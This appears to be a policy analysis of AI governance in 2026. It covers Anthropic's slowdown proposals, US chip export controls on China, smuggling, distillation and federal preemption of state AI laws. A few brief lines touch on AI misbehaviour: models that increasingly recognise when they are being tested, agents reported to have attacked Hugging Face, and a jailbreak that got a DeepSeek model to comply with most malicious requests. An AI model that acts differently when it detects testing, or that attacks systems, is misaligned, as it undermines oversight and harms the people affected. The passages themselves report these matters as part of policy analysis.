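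*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the United States could win the AI race in two ways, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. It could reach superintelligence first, which a slowdown makes less likely. Or it could produce the open-weight models, free for anyone to download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and its Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so rules that require someone to remain in charge of every frontier model would discourage American companies from releasing open-weight ones.

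Leavy is right that the United States would certainly face drawbacks, with no guarantee that China would show restraint. The objection about open-weight models applies less widely than it appears to, because the proposed law would not restrict companies well behind the frontier. Reaching superintelligence first is a victory only if the winner can control it. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

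There has been a little progress on Amodei's third step. In September the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it does not commit either country to slow AI development.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the system. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them if they get in its way, and that it was not worried enough to delay its share sale. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company unless they have the legal authority that bank supervisors have. An evaluator who works beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may end up applying for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after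 an accounting fraud.

The November essay partly answers Karpf's objection by proposing a public agency that could stop a training run. Amodei also wrote that complying with such a law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. The objection remains strong against the second step of the September plan, in which the companies would help set the limits on their own progress, and against Anthropic's voluntary measures.

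Others want development to stop. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude came between recursive self-improvement and catastrophe, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

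This argument depends on developers being unable to tell where the danger begins. If they could tell, they might be able to approach that point slowly and safely, and Amodei's capability thresholds assume that evaluators will be able to identify it. But models increasingly recognise tests, and outside reviews can appear months late. Amodei replies that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

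Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment research will take. Amodei thinks another year or two could make a big difference. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

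## Export controls on chips

Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on the United States staying ahead of China, and Anthropic wants to protect that lead mainly by limiting China's access to computing power. Most of Anthropic's other requests would create new kinds of law, but the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so this policy can be judged by its record.

### What the controls cover

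The Commerce Department decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly from its total processing performance:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits in each number)

A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just enough to need one. The later H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay below the limit.

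An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence. The bureau, which also issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. If the bureau's policy for a product is a "presumption of denial", it refuses almost every application. If the policy is "case-by-case review", officials can approve sales they consider safe. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market for a chip without changing the list of controlled products.

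The machines that make chips are the other main target. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and it has never been allowed to ship them to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need regular servicing by their makers. The US government can also restrict some foreign equipment, because it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign products made with American technology.

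Renting chips gets around both sets of rules. A Chinese company that trains a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre has not imported anything, and American export law covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them.

### How the policy has changed

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
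| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration publishes the Diffusion Rule, which sets limits for the whole world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, in effect banning it |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the Diffusion Rule two days before companies have to comply |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 again, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
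| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, for a 25% share |
| January 2026 | A new rule moves the H200 and similar chips to a more permissive licensing policy |

Until 2025 the government mostly tightened the rules as Nvidia designed chips to fit them. Since then it has reversed itself several times. The same administration blocked the H20 and, eight months later, approved the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high.

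Permission to sell H200s in China has not led to lasting sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected powerful AI to need millions of chips, and argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many. His one new request was to ban the H20 chip.

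Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule that April was more detailed. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explains: close allies with few restrictions, most other countries with some limits, and adversaries with strict controls. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule in force without a pause and to make it stricter in some respects:

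- **Country tiers.** Countries in the middle tier could obtain more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements with the US to prevent smuggling. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before it could host a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
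- **Licence-free orders.** Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit but left the number to a government committee.
- **Enforcement.** The Bureau of Industry and Security would get more money and more staff and tools for analysis and monitoring.

The concern about small orders was reasonable, because thirty shell companies that each ordered 1,700 chips would receive 51,000 without a licence, about as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in total. Anthropic also asked in the comment for export restrictions on the weights of certain AI models, fourteen months before the government used its export powers against the company.

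Two weeks later the administration withdrew the whole rule. Anthropic had defended it partly as industrial policy, warning that data centres would otherwise move abroad as solar panel and battery factories had. That argument has little to do with the dangers of AI, and a government could accept it while rejecting Anthropic's other views.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the US has acted and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the two countries are about even. To reach the first, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese developers, tighten controls on chip-making machines and spend more on enforcement. It also wanted Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and wanted the government to help American companies share information about them.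 It supported the administration's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would put much of this into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act began in December 2025 as a response to the H200 decision. Its first draft would have given Congress the same kind of oversight of chip sales to adversaries that it has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In January 2026, a House committee added a ban of at least two years on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

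The version under negotiation in December 2026 would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. It would also restrict remote access to chips in overseas data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The version introduced in April would have banned all sales of DUV lithography systems to China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US extended its own jurisdiction over their equipment. Negotiators have since softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

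The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Together, the bills address all the loopholes that Anthropic listed in May.

Nvidia and the White House helped keep an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Lawfare. This time, Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

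MATCH is the least certain of the three. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reported the Dutch government's view that the bill goes too far. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. On 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

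ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a statute would be much harder to change than today's rules, which each administration can rewrite. After the reversals of 2025, that would be an advantage for anyone who wants the controls to last, but a disadvantage if the controls turned out to be a mistake. The Blackwell ban avoids this problem because its term is short. If Congress enacts it this winter, the minimum period will end in mid-2028, around the latest date implied by Amodei's June forecast for powerful AI.

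### The four premises

Anthropic's case for the controls depends on four claims:

1. Computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI is.
2. Powerful AI is near, so a lead of a year or two could be decisive.
3. Controls slow China's AI more than they speed up its chip industry.
4. The world is safer if democracies have the lead.

Each claim in the case for export controls needs its own evidence. Someone could accept that chips matter enormously and still oppose the controls because they think powerful AI is decades away or that an arms race is the greater danger.

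### Computing power and the gap between the countries

DeepSeek's success seemed to refute the first claim. The company reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model underlying R1. Amodei answered that the cost of training a model of a given ability was always falling, by his guess about fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be enough worse than the leading American models to account for another factor of two. A Chinese model that cost about an eighth as much to train as American models of the year before therefore fit the trend. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

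His figure for falling costs also gives a rough way to convert a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose the US has k times as much computing power as China, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 4 each year, and China's computing power grows by a factor of g each year. China can then match today's best American model after

t = ln k / ln(4g) years

Anthropic cites a study's estimate that k would be about 11 if the US tightens its controls. If China's computing power did not grow at all (g = 1), the delay would be about 21 months. If it tripled every year, roughly the growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models in the years before 2025, the delay would be just under 12 months. These figures are close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic says is possible.

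The formula also implies that each further restriction achieves little. With China's computing power tripling every year, halving it at the outset would add only about three months to the delay. The calculation assumes that Chinese researchers learn of efficient new methods as soon as Americans do. The delay would be longer if American companies kept their methods secret, and shorter if Chinese companies could copy the resulting models.

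The actual gap is smaller. In May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months", and in September Amodei said the American lead was no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Yet Anthropic also cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This raises the question of why China is so close if computing power is so important.

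Part of the answer is that Huawei's output doesn't include the chips Chinese companies have imported or rented. Anthropic attributes the rest to talent, smuggling and distillation. There is now good evidence that Chinese developers have more chips than the rules were meant to allow. Without that evidence, this explanation could become an excuse, since anyone can defend a theory about chips by assuming that a successful rival has more of them.

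#### Smuggling and the quarrel with Nvidia

In April 2025, Anthropic described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about people smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics.

Nvidia was right about some of the examples. According to the article Anthropic cited, the woman with the false pregnancy was carrying about 200 ordinary Intel processors, which are no use for training a frontier model. Anthropic also cited 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, that went to China through South Korea. They were worth about $226 each, compared with around $23,500 for an H100 by Anthropic's figures.

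Anthropic was right on the larger question of whether chips were being smuggled. Its comment also cited a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers. Since then, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied the smuggling and had never before acknowledged it publicly.

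Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had lost track of its chips among customers of its customers' customers. One case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported him saying that Nvidia's inspectors were prevented from examining some boxes in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang said he had seen no proof of smuggling by the company, which denies wrongdoing.

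The amount smuggled matters more than the method. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At $23,500 a chip, the servers in the Supermicro case would contain at most about 106,000 chips. That is twice DeepSeek's reported stock but far fewer than the millions Amodei thinks powerful AI requires.

Renting chips abroad isn't limited in the way smuggling is, because nobody has to get the chips past customs. Anthropic's May paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. At the December hearing, Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers do this (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic's request to close off this route is therefore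 probably more important than its request to stop smugglers.

#### Distillation

A developer with fewer chips can also save computation by distillation, which means training a model on a huge number of answers from a stronger one. American companies refuse to serve Chinese developers or forbid them to build competing models this way. Anthropic says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around these restrictions.

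On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026, according to Reuters' November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

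Distillation is a standard technique that many companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling another company's model is not in itself a crime, though it may break a contract, so Anthropic wants Congress to legislate. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warned in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that a broad definition of "distillation attacks" could harm American developers too. He also doubted that Anthropic was the right company to complain, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated about half a million books.

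Nobody has measured how much distillation helps. One unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls matter less than Anthropic suggests, because a follower can copy abilities that it could not have developed itself. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes a lot of computing power, so fewer chips would mean less of it. But distillation would still take far less computing power than discovering the same abilities first. Computing power seems to have more effect on who leads than on how far behind the next developer is.

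### What a short lead is worth

Amodei wrote in 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, there would be a "unipolar world" in which only the US and its allies had powerful AI. He thought these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. If China did get the chips, he feared it would devote more of its talent and capital to military uses and eventually pull ahead.

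Anthropic's May paper describes a smaller benefit. If American companies make a breakthrough in 2028, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the time to set rules and strengthen their defences. Claude Mythos Preview suggests how useful that time could be. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic pointed out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

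Ding thinks Anthropic overestimates how quickly countries can put AI to use. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military ability "in weeks, not years", but adoption took decades in Ding's study of more than ten general-purpose technologies. Armies took decades to benefit from electricity, and they gained mostly in communications, transport and logistics rather than from spectacular weapons. Ding also denies that China would adopt AI faster than the US, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

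Both could be right about different uses of AI. An army must change its procedures and retrain its officers before AI can plan its supply lines, while a government can use a better model to hack into computers as soon as the model arrives. AI research could also change quickly if AI learns to build its own successors. Ding mentions this possibility, but one reader of his essay complained that he did not take it seriously. A lead of a year or two is therefore most likely to be decisive in cyberattacks and AI research, and least likely in the slower work of equipping an army.

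Ding mocks the forecast for powerful AI as "always two years away from being two years away". If powerful AI does arrive late, that would weaken the case for chip controls more than the case for most of Anthropic's other requests, because the controls may lose their effect before then, while a safety report would still be useful.

### Whether controls strengthen China's chip industry

Nvidia's main argument is that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. On this view, the money from every sale Nvidia loses funds Huawei's research, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for Chinese chips instead of American ones. China could eventually supply the rest of the world as well, and the US would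 lose its influence over both China and other countries.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right. That depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives.

#### An example with two forecasts

Suppose export controls put China's AI two years further behind for as long as China depends on American chips, but also lead China to become self-sufficient in chips after eight years instead of sixteen. The controls would then have no effect after those eight years.

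| Powerful AI arrives | If the US restricts chips now | If the US sells now and keeps the option to restrict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 3 years | China is two years further behind | China is no further behind, unless the US acts in time |
| In 12 years | China has had its own chips for four years, so there is no extra delay | China still depends on American chips, so restrictions in year 9 or 10 could put it two years behind |

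Restricting now gains two years in the first case and forfeits two in the second. If p is the probability that powerful AI arrives before China becomes self-sufficient, the expected gain in years is

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This is positive only if p is more than one half. Someone who shares Anthropic's forecast might put p at 90%, in which case the controls would add 1.6 years to the expected lead. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implied only about a 20% chance of their version of AGI by 2039. With p at 20%, restricting now would reduce the expected lead by 1.2 years, so the two sides could disagree completely about policy without either being wrong about chips.

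#### How much do controls speed China up?

The example assumes that controls halve the time China needs. If China would have taken nine years anyway, restricting now would sacrifice very little. Some evidence supports Anthropic on this point. Beijing began its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the American controls, and loosening the controls did not stop the effort. In the summer of 2025, after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

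China's progress has also been slow. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects when manufactured, the same share as in 2020. It also reported that the amount of computation Nvidia's chips could do per unit of electricity rose by 167% between its 2020 and 2024 chips, while Huawei's had risen by 14% since 2019. That comparison exaggerates China's difficulty, because electricity there is cheap and plentiful, as Anthropic says. China's inability to make enough chips is a greater obstacle, and it will be hard to overcome without EUV machines and advanced memory.

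Nvidia's objection applies less to controls on chipmaking machines than to controls on chips. Refusing to sell China an H200 creates a customer for Huawei, but Huawei will find it harder to serve that customer if China can't buy lithography machines. China will then try to build its own machines, which takes longer than designing a chip. For someone unsure when powerful AI will arrive, a measure like the MATCH Act is therefore a better choice than a ban on chips alone. It is also much harder to achieve, because the most important machines are Dutch and Japanese.

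Delays between announcing an export control and enforcing it may also give China time to stockpile the supplies it needs to withstand the control. Anthropic noted that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction, and that China's imports of chip-making machines rose 46% in 2023 as it prepared for tighter rules.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, has argued that both strict and loose controls fail. Strict ones encourage China to develop its own technology, while loose ones give it better technology to learn from. China has pursued self-sufficiency under both since 2022, which fits his argument quite well. But Reinsch is asking whether the US can keep China behind permanently, and Anthropic's case requires only a delay until powerful AI arrives. If that takes a decade or more, his objection becomes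 very hard to answer.

### Whether a democratic lead is safer

Anthropic says it wants democracies to lead in AI partly because of the danger of AI-assisted autocracy in China. The company's May paper cites facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

These are serious abuses, but China committed them with technology it already has, so chip controls could only limit how much worse they become. Ding disputes the further claim that authoritarian rule will spread around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He compares it to the belief that the internet would make dictatorships democratic, which also assumed that a technology would spread its makers' politics to its users.

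The other reason is safety. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI, the US testing agency, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can remove any safeguards they have.

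Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, which slows it down. The team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first, and its s is the probability that it avoids a disaster. If each team knows the others' capabilities and thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the leader will choose only as much safety as its lead allows.

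In the model, if an American company has a capability of 0.9 and its Chinese rival 0.8, the American company can maintain a safety level of about 0.1 without falling behind. If chip controls reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.3, that level rises to 0.6, which supports Anthropic's position. But if a second American company has a capability of 0.85, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.05, however far behind the Chinese company is.

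American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so most of the pressure on Anthropic to hurry comes from OpenAI and Google. A lead over China will not relieve that pressure unless something makes the American companies slow down together. In its May paper, Anthropic asked for a lead but not for any rule on how to use it. The pacing law that Amodei proposed in November would supply such a rule, which would make the safety argument for chip controls much stronger.

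The controls may also make the race worse. If a prominent American company tells Washington that the winner could gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead", Chinese leaders who read this have good reason to conclude that they must not come second. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American officials can use the same language to reject limits on their own companies. President Trump did so when he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that whoever wins AI wins.

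This objection is strongest for people who think misalignment is the main danger, since they care less about who builds powerful AI first than about whether both countries can agree to wait. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation on safety, especially if the two countries come to need devices built into chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls might be worth this damage but says Anthropic should acknowledge it.

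Anthropic expects China to negotiate more seriously when it is further behind. A country with fewer chips has more to gain from an agreement that limits everyone. But it also has more reason to suspect the agreement is meant to keep it behind, and the US would have to offer something in return. More chips would be an obvious offer, but Anthropic has never said when or on what terms it would support relaxing the controls.

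## State laws, the proposed federal moratorium and preemption

Only the federal government can restrict chip exports, but most American rules for AI developers have come from the states. Since 2025 the White House and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override these state rules. Anthropic says it would prefer one federal standard, but it opposed the broadest of these attempts and supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

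People often use "preemption" for measures with very different effects. The table shows how these measures could affect an Illinois requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

| Federal measure | Effect on the Illinois audit |
| --- | --- |
| A moratorium on state AI laws | Illinois could not enforce it, and no federal rule would replace it |
| A federal standard that preempts state laws | The federal rule would replace it, even if that rule required no audit |
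| A federal minimum that states may exceed | Illinois could keep it if it was stricter than the federal rule |
| Pressure from the president and federal agencies | It would remain law, but Illinois might face a lawsuit or lose federal money |

Congress could enact a moratorium on state AI laws, a federal standard or a federal minimum. A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can have the Justice Department sue the state, have agencies argue that existing federal law overrides the state's, or withhold federal money as far as Congress allows.

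### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority of big technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that many different state laws would slow American companies and help China take the lead.

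Amodei replied in the New York Times on 5 June. As Quartz reported, he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate, he accepted that states could pass narrow disclosure rules that the federal standard would later override.

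The Senate was using a special procedure for budget bills, which lets them pass with a simple majority but bars provisions that are mainly about something else. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a spending condition that states would have to observe to remain eligible for additional money from a federal broadband programme. Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their states' AI laws and some feared for the internet grants.

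Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium was less unpopular than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. There is also little sign that Amodei's article decided the outcome. The amendment's main sponsors raised concerns that don't depend on powerful AI. Blackburn had worried about child safety and privacy, and Senator Maria Cantwell spoke of robocalls and deepfakes.

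### Ten years and the forecast

Amodei's argument against the moratorium depended on how fast AI would advance. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". A ten-year moratorium that began in July 2025 would have lasted until July 2035. In June 2026 he forecast that powerful AI would probably arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If so, the moratorium would have prevented states from regulating it for its first seven or eight years. The five-year version would have lasted until mid-2030.

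Someone with a longer forecast, such as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would find this less alarming, because the moratorium would probably have expired before powerful AI arrived. But some of the dangers appeared sooner. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview nine months after the Senate vote, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year after it. A state legislator who thought powerful AI was decades away could still have wanted to respond to either event.

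Amodei also assumes that Congress would be slow. Under a moratorium on state laws, Congress could still have passed its own, and if it had passed a good one within a year, the gap in regulation would have been short. So far he has been right. In the 17 months after the vote, Congress passed no law on frontier AI, while three states did. The state laws seem more likely to have increased the pressure on Congress than to have reduced it, because a company that must obey several state laws has a reason to lobby for a single federal one, though supporters of the moratorium could argue the reverse.

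### The executive order of December 2025

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. Republicans tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. That attempt failed shortly before the president acted on his own, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025).

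Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that fifty different sets of rules made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some states were forcing developers to build "ideological bias" into their models and regulating business beyond their own borders. The order did not cancel any state law. It gave instructions to federal officials:

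- The attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempted conflicting state laws.
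- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers would draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

The exemption for child safety answered one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The threat to broadband money had a weaker legal basis, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and the Senate had just rejected this one. The disclosure standard mattered most to frontier developers because it could have replaced laws like California's SB 53 without a vote in Congress, if courts accepted that the commission had the power to adopt it.

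#### Lawsuits and agency action

The administration's first lawsuit over a state AI law concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which addressed "algorithmic discrimination" (unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions about things like jobs and loans) rather than catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that all the parties, including Colorado's attorney general, then asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might change the law. The judge paused enforcement without deciding whether the law was valid.

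On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit was not the only cause, since legislators had already amended the act once before the federal government got involved. But it may have made them more willing to compromise, and if so the administration gained something without winning in court.

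The FTC missed its March deadline and voted on 1 July to seek comments on a draft statement. Its theory is that a model deceives consumers if a state law makes it give a false answer, so the federal ban on deception overrides the state law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory succeeded, it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents and does not regulate a model's answers.

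By late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. The law firm Baker Botts had predicted slow progress because the Justice Department must sue over each law and persuade a judge to block it. Private challenges have gone badly so far. In March xAI failed to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge said the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that in September xAI again failed to block the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue.

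Both decisions were preliminary, and xAI could still win either case. The California decision is more encouraging for supporters of SB 53 because the law at issue there, like SB 53, makes developers publish information they might prefer to keep private.

### How far the state laws conflict

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not seem to conflict in the strict sense, which would mean that a company could not obey one without breaking another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls their scope and substance "very similar", apart from Illinois's audit provision.

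Where the state laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's ordinary one, so a developer that meets New York's will also meet California's. An audit for Illinois breaks no rule in California or New York. Penalties also differ, but this doesn't affect a company that complies. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

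Lawyers still disagree about how to describe the three states' laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the states have created "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits the laws better as they stand. Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill to further a national framework built by the states, because Congress and the president had been unwilling to act. The act also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI.

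State AI laws could become more of a patchwork. New York has an office that can write its own rules, and other states may copy the Illinois audit requirement but define the audit differently. If ten states each required a separate annual audit, five frontier developers would need a total of 50 audits a year. Qualified auditors are scarce, and they would spend much of their time repeating one another's work. Even strong supporters of AI regulation therefore have a good reason to want a federal standard.

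### The burden on small firms

The executive order's complaint about start-ups depends on much of the cost of compliance being fixed. If each state law cost a company $100,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork, complying with different laws in ten states would cost $1 million a year. That would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million a year, but about 0.003% of Anthropic's at the rate it was earning in the first half of 2026.

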